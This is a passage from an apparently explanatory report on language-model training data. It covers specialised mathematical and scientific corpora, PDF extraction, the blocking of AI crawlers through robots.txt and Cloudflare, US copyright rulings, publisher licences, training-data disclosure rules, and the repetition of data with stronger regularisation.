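The two arXiv corpora made almost no difference. Repetition does not explain this, because OpenWebMath was half the size of ArXiv-RedPajama and the model went over it twice as often, yet it raised the MATH score far more. Garbled equations do not explain it either, since ArXiv-RedPajama consists of the papers' LaTeX source files. In a second test, training on 40 billion tokens of ArXiv-RedPajama lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 12.5% to 11.1% and its score on a test of formal proofs from 21.7% to 11.9%.

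The most likely reason is that research papers are poor material for learning to solve problems, because their authors skip algebra that they assume readers can already do. Web pages for students show each step, and the tests use the kind of problems that students get. Shao and colleagues warn that they did not test larger models, other mathematical tasks or arXiv papers mixed with other data. They still made arXiv papers 10% of their main model's training data.

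That model, DeepSeekMath-Base, had 7 billion parameters and scored 36.2% on MATH, slightly more than the 540-billion-parameter Minerva. It started from a code model because the team had found that training on code first improved mathematical performance. In a smaller experiment, training on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics gave 15.3% on MATH, while replacing the code with general text gave 14.4%. Mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave 12.1%, less than mathematics alone. These results fit the finding by Aryabumi and colleagues that code helps most early in training, although the differences are small.

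### Larger mathematical corpora

The web had little more mathematical text than DeepSeek had already found, so Alibaba's Qwen team added text written by models. Like DeepSeek, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, started with a fastText classifier that they retrained as they found more pages. They also collected code, encyclopedia articles and exam questions, and used a small model to score everything for quality. Then they gave the best material to a 72-billion-parameter model, which extracted and tidied the problems in it and wrote new ones with answers. The first corpus had 700 billion tokens. For the second, they used a newer mathematics model to generate more problems and gathered more text from the web, books and code, especially in Chinese, bringing the total to over 1 trillion tokens.

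The table compares base models on MATH, before any training to follow instructions. The prompts differed slightly between teams.

| Model | Parameters | Specialised corpus | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | None | 8.8% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 106 billion tokens | 20.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 33.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base | 7 billion | 120 billion tokens | 36.2% |
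| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | Over 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 72 billion | Over 1 trillion tokens | 66.8% |

Some of the improvement comes from better starting models, since the general model Qwen2-72B already scored 51.1%. But the specialised 7-billion-parameter model scored higher at a tenth of the size. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers then raised scores much further.

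Neither company released its corpus. The best public ones have improved mainly through better extraction, as *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) shows. Websites display equations in many ways, including LaTeX, MathML and images, and the programs used to strip menus from web pages often delete or scramble the equations. Trafilatura, which greatly improved general web text, is one of these programs. The team, at the chip company Nvidia, therefore took the addresses of pages in earlier public collections, fetched the original versions of 230 million of them from Common Crawl, and rendered each one with Lynx, an old text-only browser that preserves the layout of equations and code. A 14-billion-parameter language model then removed the clutter and converted all the mathematics to LaTeX. After quality filtering and deduplication, 133 billion tokens remained.

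To test the result, the researchers took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, 30% of them from one mathematical corpus.

| Mathematical corpus | Tokens | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMath-Web | 264 billion | 31.6% |
| FineMath-3+ | 34 billion | 34.6% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133 billion | 44.2% |

The largest corpus produced the worst results. The Nvidia team drew its pages from the same collections as earlier developers, so much of the 10-point gain must come from recovering equations that those developers had lost. Programming scores also rose, because 4.3 million of the documents contained code that the new method left intact.

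Developers still rely on these corpora. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a pretraining mixture that includes parts of MegaMath and Nemotron-CC-Math, along with refined versions of the latter. But the supply is small for a frontier model. If mathematics made up 5% of a training run as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion tokens, the run would need 1.6 trillion tokens of it, or twelve passes over Nemotron-CC-Math. By this measure, developers have used up the good mathematical text on the web and have made up the difference with generated problems.

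They can do this because, as *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out, mathematics consists of text and a computer can check much of it. A paper in chemistry or biology only reports on something physical, and checking a new claim may require running the experiment.

### How much scientific text exists

Paper lengths measured in recent corpora can be used to estimate the stock of papers. *Olmo 3* lists 101 million academic documents, converted from PDF, with 972 billion tokens, or about 9,600 each. Galactica's 8 million full papers averaged about 9,400. These averages are close, but length varies widely by source, from 6,000 tokens for papers in the Semantic Scholar collection to 17,500 for those on arXiv.

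Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 forecast allowed for up to 170 million papers:

- Already collected for Olmo 3: 101 million × 9,600 ≈ 1 trillion tokens
- All papers: 170 million × 9,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens

Both figures are rough. "Academic documents" may include more than journal papers, and the second figure assumes the missing papers are as long as the ones developers have. Still, the total is almost certainly between 1 and 2 trillion tokens. That is about a tenth of FineWeb and about 0.3% of the 510 trillion tokens Epoch AI estimated for the indexed web.

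New papers add little training data. According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv in May 2022. At that rate, and at 17,500 tokens per paper, a year of submissions comes to 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Academic PDFs made up 13.6% of Olmo 3's mixture. At that share, a run of 32 trillion tokens would need 4.4 trillion tokens of them, almost three passes over every paper in the higher estimate. Many papers are behind paywalls, so no developer can freely use all of them. Taylor and colleagues used only open-access papers, plus abstracts where the full text was closed, and expected that the closed papers and textbooks would have made Galactica considerably better. Some developers have since bought licences from publishers.

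### Extracting text from PDFs

Most papers exist as PDF files, which record where each character sits on a page but often not the reading order. When software extracts the text, columns run together, tables collapse into strings of numbers, and equations lose their structure. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that no extraction tool handles every kind of PDF well and that most errors occur in documents with many equations and symbols.

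Models that read an image of the page make fewer of these mistakes, but the Shanghai team's model was 20 times slower than its ordinary extraction program. The team therefore ran the ordinary program on every page, counted the equations and symbols in the output, and sent only the most doubtful pages to the model. In archived libraries this was 5% of pages, which roughly doubled the total processing time, whereas sending every page would have multiplied it by 20. The team still discarded about 20% of the tokens from these libraries as garbled or duplicated. It also scored the text from PDFs on the web for educational value and kept only half of it.

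Better text extraction helps, though less for papers than for mathematical web pages. *olmOCR* (2025) tested this on a collection of academic papers that an older program had converted to text. The researchers converted the same PDFs again with a model that reads page images, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for another 50 billion tokens on each version. The new version led to an average score on a set of general tests 1.3 percentage points higher than the old one.

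Figures are a bigger loss, because a text corpus leaves them out and their captions are a poor substitute. Authors usually write captions to add to what readers can already see, so they may explain what a curve implies without describing its shape. For their next model, the Shanghai researchers cut the figures, tables and formulas out of a large collection of PDFs and had other models describe them in detail. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that this produced about 270 billion tokens of descriptions. These may contain errors, because the models worked from images of the figures and not the data behind them.

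Chemical formulas and protein sequences cause a further problem. General tokenizers split them inefficiently, and the letter C may stand for carbon in a molecule, cytosine in DNA or an option in a multiple-choice question. Intern-S1's tokenizer detects such strings and gives them their own tokens, so each token covers up to 70% more characters of chemical notation than with other models' tokenizers.

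### General models trained on scientific text

The Shanghai team built Intern-S1 because progress on general and mathematical tests had not carried over to science. Leading open-weight models had improved quickly on those tests, but their average score on three chemistry and materials tests had hardly moved. The team took an existing Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. The scientific portion is larger than the whole stock of papers because it includes web pages. As with mathematics, the team used classifiers to find relevant pages, and raised the share of relevant text in its collection from 2% to 50%.

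Intern-S1-Pro, its successor, has a trillion parameters and was trained on another 6 trillion tokens of text and images. The table compares some of its scores with those of two leading closed models of the time.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (149 scientific tasks) | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Biology-Instruction (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 52.5 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
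| MatBench (properties of materials) | 72.8 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| MSEarth-MCQ (earth science) | 65.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 63.3 | 69.0 | 60.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.6 | 89.3 | 85.9 |

The wide leads probably have little to do with papers. Biology-Instruction is also a training dataset, which the team used, so Intern-S1-Pro had practised those tasks and its rivals may not have. On questions that require understanding a research figure or image, it matches or trails Gemini 3 Pro. The practice was still useful. On 21 biology tasks the model averaged 52.5, against 39.2 for a specialised model trained on the same underlying dataset, although it did worse on four. Both Shanghai models also had further training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the scientific text.

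Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner experiment in *Data Darwinism*. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 5.37 trillion tokens, leaving out scientific content. They then continued training for 600 billion tokens, with or without text from a new 900-billion-token corpus of academic books and papers. They also wrote 150,000 expert-level questions based on scientific texts that they had kept out of training.

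Training on papers and books that had gone through only the usual extraction, deduplication and filtering brought almost no benefit, even on questions drawn from the same kind of literature. This agrees with DeepSeek's result for arXiv and extends it beyond mathematics. The researchers then had language models edit the text in two steps. The first step removed clutter and repaired broken equations and tables, which raised the average score by 0.38 points. The second spelled out skipped steps, explained terms and added analogies, which raised the score by another 0.98 points.

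| Gain over a comparison mixture | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 standard tests | 2.12 points | 2.95 points |
| Questions from scientific literature | 5.60 points | 8.40 points |

The gains were still growing at the end of training, and a mixture that was half scientific data worked best. But some of the benefit may come from the editing model rather than the papers. When it explains a step that a paper skipped, it has to add knowledge of its own, and the new model learns from that too. Using a stronger editing model raised the average by a further 0.52 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

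Larger models may benefit more from unedited papers. The larger of Qin's two models gained more from the edited corpus, and a model that already knows the background needs less explanation. None of these controlled experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how much papers help a frontier model.

### What papers leave out

Papers leave out some of the reasoning that their authors did in their heads. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2022 that people write down the main steps of an argument but not the smaller ones, so even a careful solution has gaps. They trained Galactica to write out the small steps between special markers, using 21,543 worked examples. This raised the 120-billion-parameter model's average on the mathematical parts of MMLU from 35.8% to 41.3%. Qin and colleagues' expansions fill the same kind of gap on a far larger scale.

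Papers also summarise measurements instead of reproducing them. The measurements are often in public databases, but in forms that are hard for language models to learn from. GenBank, an archive of DNA sequences, held 1.49 trillion bases in August 2022. At one token per base, that is nearly as many tokens as all the papers in the higher estimate. Taylor and colleagues used only about 0.1 billion tokens of genome sequences, so that such data would not crowd out ordinary language. The Intern-S1-Pro team turned database entries into sentences, but found that similar entries, such as related proteins, made the model more likely to memorise them, so the team had to vary the wording of the instructions dozens of times.

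The most serious omission from papers is the work that came before the result. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes a paper as the end product of a process that also includes designing experiments, investigating failures, interpreting measurements and talking to colleagues, almost none of which reaches the web. A code repository keeps some rejected changes and the reasons for them, but a chemist who tries thirty sets of conditions may publish only the one that worked. An editing model can reconstruct a missing line of algebra from the lines around it, but it cannot recover the chemist's twenty-nine unpublished results.

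## From 2023: Blocked crawlers, copyright suits and disclosure rules

For decades, site owners let crawlers copy their pages because search engines sent visitors in return. AI developers used the same access to build their corpora but offered little in exchange. From 2023, many owners began to block AI crawlers, and some with large archives sued or sold licences. By late 2026, blocking had closed off only a modest share of web text overall, but a far higher share of text from the most popular and best-maintained sites. US courts had still not settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work.

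### How robots.txt works

Website owners usually keep crawlers out with robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site. Each group of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it should not fetch. The lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" bar OpenAI's training crawler from the entire site. An asterisk in place of the name covers every crawler without a group of its own. The format dates from the mid-1990s, when owners mostly used it to stop crawlers from overloading servers or fetching endless calendar pages.

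Large developers now use different robots.txt names for different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training text, OAI-SearchBot builds its search index, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages that users ask about. Google-Extended is a name that site owners can list to limit how Google uses their pages in its AI models. It has no crawler of its own, and Googlebot still crawls the pages for search. Common Crawl, whose data goes into most training corpora, has its own crawler, CCBot, so the pages of an owner who blocks only GPTBot can still end up in those corpora.

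The rules in robots.txt are only requests. Under the official standard, they are "not a form of access authorization", as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper cites an experiment in which crawlers obeyed less often as the rules became stricter. However, two studies found that the main AI crawlers, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, followed the rules, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, notes that an owner cannot use the current format to set a price or to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. It also cites a 2025 report by the network company Cloudflare that the search company Perplexity had used undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that barred its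 crawler.

In the European Union, robots.txt has some legal weight. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that EU law lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means". The AI Act requires developers to identify and respect such reservations, and in practice most reservations are lines in robots.txt.

### The restrictions of 2023 and 2024

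OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would follow robots.txt, and site owners soon began to block its crawler. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the change across sites behind the public corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 random domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

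The researchers counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the three corpora | About 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Tokens from the largest sources | Under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | Nearly 45% |

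Within a year, about 5% of all tokens in C4 became restricted, as did at least 28% of the tokens from its largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted a much larger share, 45% of C4. Such terms are written for people, so most crawlers ignore them, but a site's owner may be able to enforce them in court.

Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI models and 4.1% for Meta, so no single developer lost the full 28%. Site owners seem to have blocked the crawler names they knew, and some got the names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic told the researchers it did not own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic uses.

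Anyone with a copy of C4, which dates from 2019, can still train on all of it. A new robots.txt rule applies only to later visits, so the restrictions mainly reduce the supply of recent text.

These restrictions have little effect on forecasts of when text will run out. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 5% of the supply brings the date forward by three weeks, losing 28% by four and a half months, and losing the 45% restricted by terms of service by eight months. This calculation assumes that all tokens are equally useful, but owners of sites with good text are more likely to block crawlers.

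### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later surveys give very different figures because they cover different kinds of site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million websites that Chrome users visit most. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 young software and finance companies. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 popular pages.

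| Sites | Date | What they block | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites | May 2025 | At least one AI crawler | 60.0% | *Is Misinformation More Open?* |
| Misinformation sites | May 2025 | At least one AI crawler | 9.1% | *Is Misinformation More Open?* |
| Top thousand sites | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Top million sites | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
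| Popular pages | 2026 | At least one AI crawler by name | 12.7% | Zyte |
| Young companies | Oct. 2026 | At least one training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Five national domains | Oct. 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 1.3% | Lawenda |

Zyte reaches its headline figure by adding the 27.2% of sites that ban all crawlers with an asterisk, a rule that may have nothing to do with AI. The young companies want customers and AI assistants to find them, so their low rate is no surprise. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI answers.)

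Many site owners may have opted out without deciding to. Lawenda compared each file with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use, and found that these companies' defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. He also found that his main sample, taken from Common Crawl's lists of domains, undercounts opt-outs because sites that block CCBot tend not to appear there. The lists miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.3% of sites opted out.

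The evidence that blocking has changed which text developers can get is clearer than the evidence that it has lowered the quality of that text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu had collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains now bar Common Crawl from collecting. Yet the share of FineWeb that its classifier rates as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Text from news outlets with a good record for accuracy, however, fell from 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. More than half of these outlets block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a poor record. Blocking probably explains part of the fall, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in the crawl.

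### Default blocking and paid crawling

Traffic to more than 20% of web domains passes through Cloudflare's network, so the company can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2025, it introduced a one-click option to block AI bots and a marketplace for charging them.

A year later, Lee and Becker announced a stricter default in *Your site, your rules*. From 15 September 2026, when a new domain joined its network, Cloudflare would block training crawlers, and agents acting for a user, from the domain's pages with advertisements. Search crawlers would still get through, and owners could change the setting. Blocking training would entirely block any crawler used for both search and training, including Googlebot, which few site owners can do without.

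By the deadline, Cloudflare had found a way to avoid that choice. *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes an "Accountable" designation for mixed crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that lets site owners refuse training and stay in search results. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also began rewriting customers' robots.txt files to match their settings, on both free and paid plans.

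Blocking crawlers by default may matter more than the earlier option to block them. In Lawenda's data, opt-outs that a platform turns on by default cover 60% to 95% of its sites, while those that owners must turn on themselves cover at most 2.1%. Cloudflare's rule covers only new domains and pages with advertisements, so its effect will grow slowly. Lawenda's survey came too soon after the rule to show much of that effect.

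Paid crawling is at an earlier stage. Under Cloudflare's scheme, a crawler that requests a page receives the standard web code 402 and a price, and must agree to pay before it gets the text. The scheme was still in closed testing in September 2026, according to *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026). That July, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) had opened a waiting list for a broader service that lets owners charge for any page or dataset.

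Developers may resist paying by the page because they would have to buy pages before judging whether to keep them. Epoch AI puts the average web page at 7,000 bytes of text, or roughly 1,750 tokens, so a corpus the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens) would need about 8.6 billion pages. At an assumed price of one cent each, those pages would cost $86 million, which a large developer could easily afford. But if it kept only 1.6% of the text it bought, the share kept for DCLM-Baseline, the cost would exceed $5 billion.

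### What US courts have decided

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. In the AI cases, the purpose and the market effect have mattered most.

**Books.** Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something new. He also found that scanning a purchased book was lawful because the digital copy replaced the printed one. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them.

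That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covers about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. It excludes many of the files because they were duplicates or lacked the necessary copyright registration. The payment settles claims about past copying but gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future.

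At 125,000 tokens per book, $3,000 per book is 2.4 cents per token. A trillion tokens of books would cost $24 billion at that rate. If buying and scanning a second-hand copy cost $20, an assumed figure, the same eight million books would cost $160 million. Under Alsup's ruling, buying and scanning printed copies may therefore be the cheapest lawful way to obtain books, at least those that a developer can find in print.

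Two days after Alsup's decision, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. Alsup had compared authors' fear of competition from AI-written books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because a single person with a language model can produce countless competing works. He expected training without permission to be illegal in many cases, but Meta won largely because the authors offered no useful evidence of harm to their sales.

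In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the start-up ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's competing database. The court held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times. ROSS's tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text. The fair use question would be harder for a chatbot that answers legal questions from the same summaries.

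Judges also disagree about what counts as harm. The trial judge in this case, Stephanos Bibas, had included damage to a potential market for training data. Both California judges refused to count lost licence fees for training, because doing so assumes that developers owe them. If higher courts side with Bibas, every licence a publisher sells will strengthen its case against developers who do not pay.

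**Code.** In 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Doe v. GitHub*), arguing that Copilot reproduced code without the author's name or licence, in breach of open-source licences and of a US law against removing copyright notices. In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about notices because the programmers had not shown Copilot producing identical copies of their code. He let the licence claim continue and allowed an appeal on whether copies must be identical. The programmers did not claim that training on their code infringed copyright, so even a final decision would not settle whether training on public code is fair use.

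**News and forums.** The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. OpenAI considered the Times's suit "without merit", according to a December 2024 feature in Nature. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* by the writers' group Authors Alliance (2026). Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, relying mainly on its terms of use instead of copyright. That case tests whether websites' terms of use, which cover 45% of C4, can be enforced against a crawler.

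US developers can therefore train on lawfully acquired books with some confidence, but the rulings that support this come from trial judges, and other courts need not follow them. Using pirated copies exposes developers to serious liability. No US court has decided the central question for news or code.

### Licences and their prices

Some publishers decided to sell their content to AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could earn more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Reuters reported that Google's deal for Reddit posts was worth about $60 million a year. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found signs of such deals in robots.txt files, where The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde, Bild and the Washington Post allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others.

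Scientific publishers own much of the text that developers of open corpora cannot access. Wiley told investors in 2024 that it expected $44 million from two sales of content for training. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, received an initial $10 million from Microsoft and expected about $75 million from AI deals that year. For general books, HarperCollins offered a three-year licence at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, according to the Authors Guild. That fee is more than Anthropic paid per book in its settlement, and comes to 4 cents a token for a book of 125,000 tokens.

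Some publishers will not sell training rights at these prices. According to Lorica, Princeton University Press let AI research tools search selected books but withheld the right to train on them. Offering search access is safer for a publisher because it can stop supplying the books later, whereas a developer cannot easily remove a book from a trained model.

Licensing also favours rich companies. Longpre told Nature that academics would suffer most from these deals because they cannot pay. Academics also lose access when an owner blocks Common Crawl to keep out commercial developers.

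### Disclosure in California

Because developers stopped describing their training data in detail around the time the lawsuits began, much of what the public now knows about it comes from new disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law does not define how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, and OpenAI's was especially general.

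Elon Musk's company xAI sued instead, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 4 March to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and in July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting disclosure. The trade-secret argument looks weak because competitors are complying while revealing so little.

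### What the EU summaries reveal

The EU's requirements are more specific. Since August 2025, anyone who releases a general-purpose model there has had to publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

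OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from September, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, dates from July. Both companies use nearly every kind of source listed on the form.

| Source | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Other media | Images, audio and video | Images |
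| Public datasets | Common Crawl and others, including scientific text and code | Common Crawl and others, including some from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Own crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Licensed data | Answered "other": partnerships that may include archives and metadata | Yes, text and images |
| Private data from other suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| User data | ChatGPT, Codex and similar products, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users submit as feedback or agree to share; staff use of internal models |
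| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and specialised internal and outside models | From unnamed language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased |
| Expert-made data | Examples of office work by experienced professionals | Not mentioned |
| Physical texts | Not mentioned | "Acquired physical texts" |

The two companies' stated policies differ on Common Crawl. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply a site's robots.txt rules for GPTBot to text from public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. Anthropic describes only how ClaudeBot behaves. A site owner who blocks ClaudeBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, therefore has no assurance that Anthropic will leave the site's text out of its training data.

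"Acquired physical texts" is consistent with the scanning that Alsup approved, though Anthropic does not say how many books it used or whether they are the same ones. A source missing from one column may have been used but not mentioned. For example, Anthropic could have listed expert-written examples under private data from suppliers.

OpenAI gives the collection period for GPTBot as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", but the company was founded in December 2015. OpenAI doesn't explain the 2013 start date, though it may have included older data from someone else.

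The form also omits the most useful numbers, since developers report the size of their text data only by choosing one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found six in the top band, including those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. A frontier model trained on ten times as many tokens as SmolLM3 would be in the same band.

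The two companies also don't say what share of training came from each source. Common Crawl could have supplied most of the tokens for GPT-6 Astra or a small minority. Even knowing the size of each source would not show its share without its mixture weight, as Chinchilla's mixture showed.

The European Commission requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domains, with a shorter list for small companies. OpenAI instead lists categories, such as patent collections and document-sharing services, and Anthropic does much the same. A newspaper cannot tell from these documents whether either company used its articles.

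Independent graders reached a similar verdict on the summaries as a whole. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a scoring method that researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla developed, with 242 measures of clarity, completeness and usefulness. In January 2026 the researchers could find only five summaries, none from a major developer. By August there were 39, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

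The lab graded 38 of them. Most earned a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the sites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which versions, so outsiders could not tell which pages were in the data. In a preliminary count, the lab found that 20 summaries were missing. Among Chinese developers, it found a summary only from MiniMax and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, although these companies publish more about their training in technical reports than OpenAI or Anthropic does on the official form.

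## From 2023: Repeated, rewritten and generated text

As new text became harder to obtain, developers had more reason to get more out of the text they already had. They can repeat it, or have a language model rewrite it or write new text. In small experiments, better methods of repetition have improved models as much as having two to five times as much text would. Rewriting has become a standard step in building large corpora. Text that models write from scratch has a weaker record, but the collapse that some researchers predicted would happen only if developers discarded their human-written text, which they have little reason to do.

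### Repetition with stronger regularisation

Muennighoff and colleagues had found that about four passes over a dataset did little harm, but their formula could not represent the overfitting that further passes cause in real models. An overfitted model has begun to memorise details of particular pages and predicts other text less well. Regularisation means training settings that discourage this. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, the value OpenAI used for GPT-3.

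In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size, the best values were far from standard practice.

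| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models always had lower loss. The loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43. The best loss with standard weight decay was 3.75.

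Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions helped even more. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43. The researchers extrapolated a loss of 3.17 for infinitely many, infinitely large models. They estimate that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for single models and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for averaged ones. For the models they actually trained, the figures were lower, at 2.09 times for the best single model and 3.75 times for the best group of five.

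Saving data this way takes a great deal of compute. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1,100 times what the 20-to-1 rule would assign to that much text. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, so an increase of that size would take about five years. A group of models also takes more compute to run than a single model. To reduce this, they generated text with a group of eight, mixed it with the original tokens, and trained a single model with 300 million parameters on the mixture. That model kept 83% of the group's advantage.

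They also tried the approach on mathematics, training eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Some of this advantage comes from ordinary tuning, because a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

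Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the Chinchilla formula as a separate penalty. In the simplest version, the loss is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

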